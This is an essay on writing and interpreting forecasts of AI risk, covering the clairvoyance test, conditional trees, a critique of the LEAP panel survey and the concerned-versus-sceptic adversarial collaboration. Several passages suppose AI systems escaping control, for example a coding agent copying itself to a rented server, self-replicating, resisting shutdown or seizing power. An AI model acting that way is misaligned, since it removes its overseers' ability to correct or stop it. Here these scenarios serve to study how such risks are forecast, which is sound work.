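3. Pick one meaning and choose an outcome that people could observe.
4. Set a date.
5. Choose a judge, such as an official statistic or a panel of experts.
6. Apply the clairvoyance test. Imagine someone who knows everything that will happen but can't read your mind. If that person would have to ask what you meant, the question isn't ready.

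Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano's version of the claim that AI will escape human control. Unless alignment methods improve, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence it creates.

The question "Will AI escape human control by 2035?" fails the clairvoyant test. Suppose the clairvoyant foresees that a company's coding agent will copy itself to a rented server in 2031 and run there for nine days before an engineer notices and deletes it. To answer, the clairvoyant would have to ask whether nine days is long enough to count as escape, and whether it matters that the engineer could have deleted the agent at any time.

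The phrase could mean at least four things. An AI system might keep running where its developers can't reach it, or it might gather money and influence against their wishes. AI systems might take away people's ability to vote, travel or use their own money. Or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The second and third questions in this table summarise ones that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, and the other two are invented.

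| Question | What it counts by mistake | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, will an AI system run for 30 days on computers its developer can't access, after the developer has tried to stop it? | A simple program that copies itself and does nothing else | A system that stays on the company's computers and deceives the staff |
| By 2050, will developers have to try to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million? | A system that they shut down successfully | A system that nobody notices, or that nobody is able to try to stop |
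| By 2030, will AI systems in some country do serious administrative harm, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election? | Possibly, a government using AI to enforce its own policy | AI that makes every major decision but leaves people's votes, money and movements alone |
| On 1 January 2050, will most of a panel of 100 AI researchers say that humans could not shut down the most powerful AI systems? | A loss of control that people later reverse | A takeover so complete that nobody can convene the panel |

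The second question is a good warning sign but a poor definition, because a clumsy attempt to escape would probably make the answer "yes", while a perfect escape might not.

None of the four questions includes Christiano's word "permanently", because no date would be late enough to confirm that a loss of control was permanent. The last question passes the clairvoyance test because the clairvoyant can foresee how the panel will vote. This is slightly unsatisfying, since "could not shut down" is still vague and the panelists now have to decide what it means instead of the forecasters.

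### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted questions that would be settled fairly soon and whose answers would help predict a distant outcome. They spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, using the 2022 tournament's definition of extinction. They then named earlier events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of possible events that shows how much each would raise or lower the chance of the final outcome.

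The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much, on average, learning the answer should change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of some warning event at 20%. She would raise her extinction estimate to 30% if the event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. One simple measure of how useful it is to ask whether the event will happen is the average size of the change in her estimate, which is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 90% but had only a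 one-in-a-thousand chance would score about 0.16 points, because it almost certainly wouldn't happen and her estimate would then barely change.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with popular ones from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The best question overall asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove about 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, which is a small share but much more than the 0.28% for the best popular question. These estimates are rough because they come from eight people making difficult conditional forecasts, some of them very quickly.

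Trees are probably more useful for finding out what people mean. If two experts both put the risk at 10%, but one would be most alarmed by a failure to align advanced AI and the other by a new way to make pathogens, they probably have different disasters in mind. McCaslin and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of difference between groups. Superforecasters got the most information from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about alignment and advanced capabilities.

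The main drawback is the labour. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews in future, with only one or two questions written from each. Another drawback is that the scores depend on the final outcome the researchers choose. An expert who fears permanent but bloodless AI rule might consider the question about administrative harm the most important, but it is scored only on how informative it is about extinction.

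### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has regularly surveyed over 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. Many of its questions have clear resolution criteria, so the institute can check over the years who was right.

In May and June 2026 the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. This is one of several thresholds in use. Respondents gave separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

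| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the later two dates. It doesn't follow that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. Rapid progress may tend to occur in worlds where governments have failed to regulate AI, and some of the extra risk would then come from that failure.

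The term "AI-related" is also somewhat ambiguous. In a rapid-progress world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some who gave a higher share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI to choose targets might count as AI-related. Someone who expected the same war but blamed the politicians would give AI a smaller share.

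To turn the two columns into an overall forecast, we would need to know how likely experts think each scenario is. The panel's first survey seemed to provide this.

### A predicted share reported as a probability

In that survey, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress at that time. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

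Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, explained it in November 2025 in an update to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a prediction that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" doesn't mean that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

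The blogger titotal wrote a fuller analysis in December, pointing out that the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid? (This is how the main text presented the answers.)
- How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? (This is how a footnote described the question.)
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (This is what the survey asked.)

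To see how the first and third differ, let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share the expert expects to choose it if it isn't. The expected share is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose the expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance and that nine in ten panelists will judge correctly either way, so *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. The expected share is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1 = 0.284, or 28.4%. It is higher than 23% because rapid progress probably won't happen, and in that case a tenth of the panel will still say it did.

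Working backwards is harder. If an expert predicts a share *s*, then

*p* = (*s* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

The survey asked only for *s*. The table shows four experts who all answer 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't (*b*) | Expert's probability of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

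If an expert expected the panel to split the same way whatever happened, *a* would equal *b* and the answer would contain no information about *p*.

Even an expert with clear views on *p*, *a* and *b* had to decide which number to write down. In the 28.4% example, the expert thinks the share will be either 90% or 10%, with 10% much more likely. The best answer is the mean, 28.4%, under a scoring rule that squares the errors, and the median, 10%, under one that uses their absolute size. According to titotal, the institute's rule squares them. Probably few respondents worked this out while answering a question that ran to three and a half pages.

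Bouchard made a related point by asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, erupted between now and then. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard thought someone who gave an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%. But if the scoring rule squares the errors, the best answer is 51%, that person's probability. The institute's method can therefore recover a probability when the judges are sure to agree and respondents understand the scoring. With a label like "rapid progress", either condition could fail.

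At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question. If most of the panel also misread it and gave the probability of each scenario, the institute's original description matched their beliefs better than the corrected one. There is no way to tell from the answers whether they did.

### The institute's replies

The institute asked about the panel's vote because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. The vote will be a definite number, so the institute can measure accuracy and reward it. Ezra Karger of the institute also gave the example of Bob, an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say yields more useful information than asking for his own verdict.

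In reply, titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable but argued that a single question can't separate Bob's views about AI from his views about his colleagues. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or because they think the panel will choose at random.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and its announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by other evidence. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but less so for readers who wanted to know how fast experts expect AI to improve, since few of the 18 questions addressed that directly. I think the institute should adopt titotal's proposed fix, which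 is to ask experts for the probability directly and then add scoreable questions about the panel.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's separate objection that respondents had no option for near-stagnation. Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress, such as household robots that can unload a dishwasher. Seeing three fairly ambitious scenarios could have led respondents to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" lets the slow scenario stand for anything slower, that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

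In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. AI's progress in software and research during 2026 makes that estimate hard to defend. But the objection to the design doesn't depend on the estimate, and the institute could test the objection by showing half of the panel a fourth scenario with very little progress.

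*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving several of the institute's researchers, instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This is an improvement because a minority of mistaken panelists no longer affects the answer. Suppose 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 20% would if it wasn't. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should predict that 29% of panelists will choose "rapid" on average, but should give "rapid" only a 23% chance of being the most common choice.

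The new answer still equals *p* only if the expert trusts the majority. In titotal's example, the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress and a 20% chance of seeing it where there is none, so the same expert should answer 36%. The economists in the study gave an average of 14%. In their discussion, Karger and colleagues call this figure the scenario's probability "of occurring", which is a smaller version of the original mistake.

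### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Karger and colleagues studied why experts disagree about AI's effect on the US economy. Two economists might forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about the AI itself. The study asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts and other groups to forecast growth and employment, both overall and under each scenario.

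The analysis uses the law of total variance. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. If *Y* is economic growth and *S* is the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]),

where E means "average" and the bar means "given". The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Karger and colleagues then divide each term again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between them. If *F* is the forecaster and *m* = E[*Y* | *S*] is the growth that the group as a whole expects in a scenario, the full formula is

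Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*, *F*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*, *F*] | *S*)] + E[Var(*m* | *F*)] + Var(E[*m* | *F*]).

Two invented pairs of forecasters show what the parts measure. The first pair agree that growth will be 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their average is 25%, so the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × (6 − 2)² = 3. The variance of their two probabilities is 0.15², so disagreement about the scenario contributes 0.15² × (6 − 2)² = 0.36, or 12% of the total. The other 88% comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

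Both forecasters in the second pair give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If progress is rapid, one expects 8% growth and the other 4%. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario have a variance of 4, which is multiplied by the 25% chance of that scenario and so contributes 1. Uncertainty about which scenario will occur again contributes 3, for a total of 4. The last column of the table gives the study's results for economists' forecasts of annual growth up to 2030.

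| Part of the variance, in the order of the formula | First pair | Second pair | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 25% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 88% | 75% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 12% | 0% | 0.3% |

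Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. Where they disagree, the effects of AI account for roughly 50 times as much variance as the choice of scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore disagree with Cunningham and conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics.

These figures are easy to misread. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that describes 5.2% of the variance as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". But only 0.3 of those 5.2 points are disagreement, and the other 4.9 are individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The first invented pair shows how different disagreement and uncertainty can be, since the pair disagree only about the scenario and that disagreement is still only 12% of the total.

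The study's method probably understates disagreement about AI somewhat. For this calculation, it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who expect slow progress and those who expect moderate progress count as agreeing about AI. Economists disagreed a lot about how likely the slow scenario is, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are close together. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that separating the scenarios would move only about 1% of the total variance from disagreement about effects to disagreement about AI. That would be several times the reported 0.3%, but still far below 16.1%.

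A more serious problem is that economists may have pictured different things when they read "rapid". The scenario includes both research by AI and highly capable robots. Suppose two economists agree that AI researchers alone would bring 3% growth and that adding the robots would raise it to 6%. If one assumes the robots will arrive and the other assumes they will lag behind, the first will forecast 6% and the second 3% for the same scenario. The method would count this as a disagreement about economics, although they differ only in what they took the scenario to include.

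Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was limited. In the written reasons, forecasters who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This is only partly reassuring, because if half of the economists made that assumption and the other half took the description literally, the forecasts would still rest on two readings. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the robots would show how much the difference matters.

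The study's sample may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations about AI, who are often the ones arguing in public. Its result could therefore be right for economists in general while Cunningham's is right for the public debate.

### What a precise question can lose

The May–June 2026 panel survey also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out.

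The resolution criteria worked, because everyone can agree that the answer is still "no". But some respondents may have cared mainly about whether a government would ever cut off access to a powerful model, and the answer to that question is "yes". The forecast could mislead if someone later cites it as evidence about government intervention in general, because the word "initial" narrows what it covers.

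A precise question can even reverse the order of two experts' views. Take the question about developers spending over $5 million to disable a power-seeking AI. Suppose two experts agree that this would happen in 30% of futures where AI really escapes control, since many escapes would be too fast or too subtle to fight. They also agree that it would happen in 40% of the other futures, as a scare that developers contain. One expert gives a real escape a 10% chance and the other 50%. By the same formula as before, their forecasts should be:

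- 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 40% = 39% for the less worried expert
- 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35% for the more worried one

A reader who took the question as a measure of concern about losing control would rank them the wrong way round.

Researchers could also ask both experts for the 30% and the 40%, then solve for the original probabilities. But small errors in their answers would change the result a lot. If the less worried expert said 41% instead of 40%, the calculated chance of a real escape would be 18% instead of 10%. It is safer to ask the vague question too, have each expert write down what they take it to mean, and report the answer next to the precise forecast.

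## Adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters

Two forecasters can give probabilities that differ by a factor of 200 even when a question has exact resolution criteria. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a joint study to find or test what divides them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to "angry science", the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder in which hardly anyone concedes a point. He said in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that critics in these exchanges tend to caricature a position, refute its weakest argument and claim to have destroyed the whole position.

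Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for doing better:

1. The two sides choose an arbiter they both trust, who collects the data and keeps the records.
2. They agree on a first study and write down which results would change their minds, at least somewhat.
3. They accept in advance that this study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another.
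4. They publish together, with separate discussions of whatever they still dispute.

The adversarial collaboration protocol requires forecasters to commit to an interpretation of the evidence before they see it, whereas in a debate people can wait for the evidence and then explain why it doesn't count.

The 2001 dispute was itself about the meaning of the word "and". Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people given a later version read "bank tellers and active feminists" as two groups added together, as in "friends and colleagues". On that reading, it makes sense to give a higher number than for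 bank tellers alone.

Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as two groups. He expected the error to disappear, and Kahneman expected it to stay. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they had separate groups of students estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. The table gives the average estimates.

| Description | One other category to judge | No other category | Five other categories |
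|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The results supported Hertwig when students had nothing else to judge and Kahneman when they did. Neither gave up his theory, but both now had evidence that the misreading of "and" explained the error well in some conditions and poorly in others.

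Kahneman came to expect little persuasion from adversarial collaboration, saying that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". After an unwelcome result, they find objections that hadn't occurred to them when they agreed to the test. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 participants in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. People whose projects had collapsed didn't reply, so the true record is probably worse.

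*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that adversarial collaborations are rare, seldom decisive and no cure for bias. That is a fair objection if the aim is to declare a winner, but two people can still learn whether they disagree about words or about the world, even if neither changes their mind.

### The tournament that prompted the study

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates often assume these risks are big enough to matter, but few people say what probability they start from.

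The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Both groups hardly changed their forecasts after months of discussion. Their forecasts of near-term progress were closer. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

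By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, experts had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. This favours the experts, but less than it seems to, because someone who gave high probabilities to everything would also look good on the events that happened. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, since a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how dangerous it is.

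Some critics thought the two groups had failed to agree because they hadn't engaged enough, or because the experts weren't the people best able to argue that AI is dangerous. The institute designed a smaller, more intensive project to test these explanations.

### Eleven concerned, eleven sceptical

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the team expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study,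 recommended many of them.

The sceptics read essays on why AI might be dangerous and put questions to specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the probability of the same outcome, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

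| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, mostly for reasons other than being persuaded by a sceptic. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said that politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that fell outside the definition, so that person may have been no less worried than before.

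At the end of the project, the groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 170, and the most worried sceptic's forecast was below that of the least worried member of the concerned group. In a survey afterwards, each group could also summarise the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other group used. By Chalmers' test, this is strong evidence of substantive disagreement, because the two sides still disagree about whether the event will happen when "existential catastrophe" is replaced with its definition. We can't tell from the study how much the definition had narrowed the gap, because nobody first asked the same people for a p(doom) without defining "doom".

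The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median sceptic gave 1%. That ratio is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe but still large, so the dispute wasn't about whether a few people would survive in remote places, either.

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the sceptics gave 90%. But they expected different consequences. Some sceptics thought that the remaining tasks would matter a great deal, or that AI would need far better robots before it could take power. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

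Some of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something much more capable.

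### How much a crux is worth

The team and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event described was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

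The team ranked the cruxes by their value of information, the measure used for the conditional trees. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it on a logarithmic scale, not as an average change in percentage points, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The calculation starts from a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

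which is 0 when somebody is certain and 1 when they think the chances are even. The value of information is a person's uncertainty now minus their average uncertainty once they know the answer to the crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The calculation is then:

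- Uncertainty now: *H*(25%) = 0.811
- Average uncertainty afterwards: 0.2 × *H*(6.2%) + 0.8 × *H*(29.7%) = 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769
- Value of information: 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042

Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.811, so this crux is about 5% as informative as that knowledge. The best question in the study for the median concerned participant was also about 5% as informative, and the best for the median sceptic was nearly 10%, though sceptics had far less uncertainty to remove.

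The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they both know the answer to a question. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, giving the two people invented names.

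| Participant | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptical) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

They are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would put them about 30.3 points apart, and a "no" 19.2. To weight these, the team combined the pair's estimates of the finding into a single 22.2% chance, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then

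0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 21.48 points. The difference seems to arise because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it would shrink by 5.35%, and then reduced the original 22.7-point gap by that percentage. On either calculation, about 95% of the gap would remain.

The gap between Yael and Blake is expected to narrow mostly because Yael would worry less in the more likely case, where METR doesn't find these abilities, rather than because both would move toward each other's view. If METR did find them, Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02.

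Resolving other cruxes would push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both thought this halving unlikely, so they should expect to disagree more once the question resolves. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

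Participants also disagreed about which answers would be good news. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would not change it. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Two experts who give the same forecast for growth may therefore draw opposite conclusions from it.

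### Does a thousand-year question reveal agreement?

The thousand-year estimates mentioned earlier, 40% from the concerned group and 30% from the sceptics, came from a survey that a participant suggested. They cover the chance that AI will cause at least one of three outcomes: extinction, a halving of the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

These similar totals could mean that the groups share a view the narrower question missed, or that the broader question added different fears together. If the groups share a view, their answers should also be similar for each period.

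| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |
| Sceptical | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up exactly to the totals, because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups' answers for each period are far apart. If humanity reaches 2200 without any of these disasters, the concerned group's medians imply about a 2% chance of one by 3023 (1% out of the remaining 62%), while the sceptics' imply about 25% (20% out of roughly 80%), which would make the sceptics the more pessimistic group from 2200 on. The thousand-year totals are close largely because the concerned group's early risk happens to be about as large as the sceptics' later risk.

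The two groups also fear different disasters. Before 2100, the concerned group's medians for deliberate, accidental and misuse-driven extinction add up to 15.5%, almost half of its 35% total. The sceptics' medians add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% total. The sceptics mostly worry about disasters that humanity survives. If somebody asked both groups about "AI doom in the next thousand years" and they answered 40% and 30%, much of their apparent agreement would hide a disagreement about which disasters they expect.

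The sceptics don't think AI is safe, despite their headline figure of 0.12% against the concerned group's 20%. They gave severe harm this century about a one-in-thirteen chance. Their median forecast for a large fall in well-being due to human misuse of AI was 4%, against 2% for the concerned group. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. This agreement about what to do doesn't depend on asking a looser question.

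Other decisions depend heavily on when the danger comes. If nearly all of it comes before 2100, delaying powerful AI by ten years to work on safety could be worth a lot. If most of it comes after 2200, there is time to learn from smaller accidents, and the same delay is harder to justify.

### Wordings that remained ambiguous

The METR question was the best shared crux, but it was still ambiguous. Readers of the published report found two meanings in "avoiding being deactivated". It could mean that an AI system rents space from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever someone deletes an old one, or that it breaks into secure private computing clusters and keeps running there, which is much harder. If Blake had the harder version in mind and Yael the easier one, their forecasts of 15% and 31.5% may not reflect any disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

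Some participants had noticed the problem. One concerned forecaster wrote that the answer "varies massively with what exactly is required to trigger 'resist shutdown'". A sceptic pointed out that a model might have the three abilities only in a very weak form. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may shape what they imagine. A worried person who is told that an AI will resist being shut down may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic may picture something that barely meets the criteria.

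The team also asked when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". Readers asked whether displacement includes people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or gradually enhancing themselves until they are more machine than human. Someone who counts the advisers could give a date centuries earlier than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same future. The 405-year gap may therefore partly reflect different readings of the question. The question compared AI's power over humans to humans' power over other species, which makes the adviser reading less natural, but some participants didn't see displacement as necessarily bad.

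Conditional questions were also ambiguous. Forecasters could read "How likely is catastrophe if governments regulate AI?" as asking about the effect of regulation or about the kind of world in which governments would regulate. A forecaster might think that the rules reduce risk but that governments would pass them only after something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants answered in the second sense, so a higher estimate doesn't show that they considered regulation harmful.

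Even the main outcome was not always described accurately. The guide to the study's data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, describes the central forecast as the probability of "human extinction due to AI by 2100", although the question also covered collapse. The omission probably makes little difference to the sceptics' tiny probabilities. But it matters for someone like one reader of the report, who otherwise sided with the concerned group but put extinction at perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

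### Limits, and a version with AI assistance

The team chose the study's 22 participants because their views were far apart and they were likely to discuss the subject well. The study therefore can't show how much AI experts in general disagree, or how much of their disagreement is verbal. Different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a 170-fold gap, but they could easily explain why one expert says 5% and another 10%. The sample was also too small to rank most of the cruxes reliably.

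The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the later one deadlier. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, yet political attention was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

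Persuasion failed almost completely, but that doesn't mean one side was stubborn, since nobody learned much new about AI in 2100 by reading forum posts in 2023. The near-term questions will provide some evidence when they resolve in 2030, though they were never expected to close most of the gap between the two groups.

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined a dispute about why people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. Two camps disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the group is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted and organised each side's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, which found that the overestimate does grow. After seeing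 the results, the two camps became closer in how confident they were about the main hypotheses.

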